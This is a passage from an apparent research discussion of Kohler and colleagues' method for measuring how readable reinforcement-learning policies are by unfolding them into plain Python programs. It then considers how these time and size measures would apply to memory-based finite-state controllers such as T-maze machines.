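The measurements would mean little if only some policies used fast library routines, so Kohler and colleagues "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program with every calculation written out in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same result however many parameters they had.

They applied the method to roughly 40,000 policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees did better than neural networks on time, which fits earlier user studies. On size, a neural network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the computer follows only one path through a tree, but someone reading the whole policy has to follow every path. No single type of policy balanced performance and readability best in every environment. A small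 neural network did best in Lunar Lander, and a tree did best in Pong.

The comparison with user studies is indirect, since Kohler and colleagues checked their results against published conclusions and didn't ask people to read the unfolded programs. They also note that a program's unfolded size changes from step to step if it contains a loop whose length depends on the situation, and that they didn't examine the effect of many zero weights, which could greatly shorten the calculation.

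All the policies Kohler and colleagues tested choose an action from the current state alone, without memory, so their measurements may not suit extracted machines well. A finite-state controller looks up one entry to choose an action, so the T-maze controller and the controller with up to 474,000 entries could take about the same time per action. Their sizes would differ enormously, which seems right. But to predict an action from a history, a person first has to find the current node, which can mean going through every observation since the start. Whole episodes may therefore be a more natural unit for timing policies with memory. Kohler and colleagues also measured time over whole episodes, which didn't change their comparisons, and they leave a closer study of such measures to future work.

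Both measurements would also give nearly the same result for the two T-maze machines. A person looking at the table could predict either machine's next action equally well. A study could instead let people read the table for a few minutes, take it away, and then ask for predictions. People would probably remember "the cue was right" more easily than a rule about odd and even cells.
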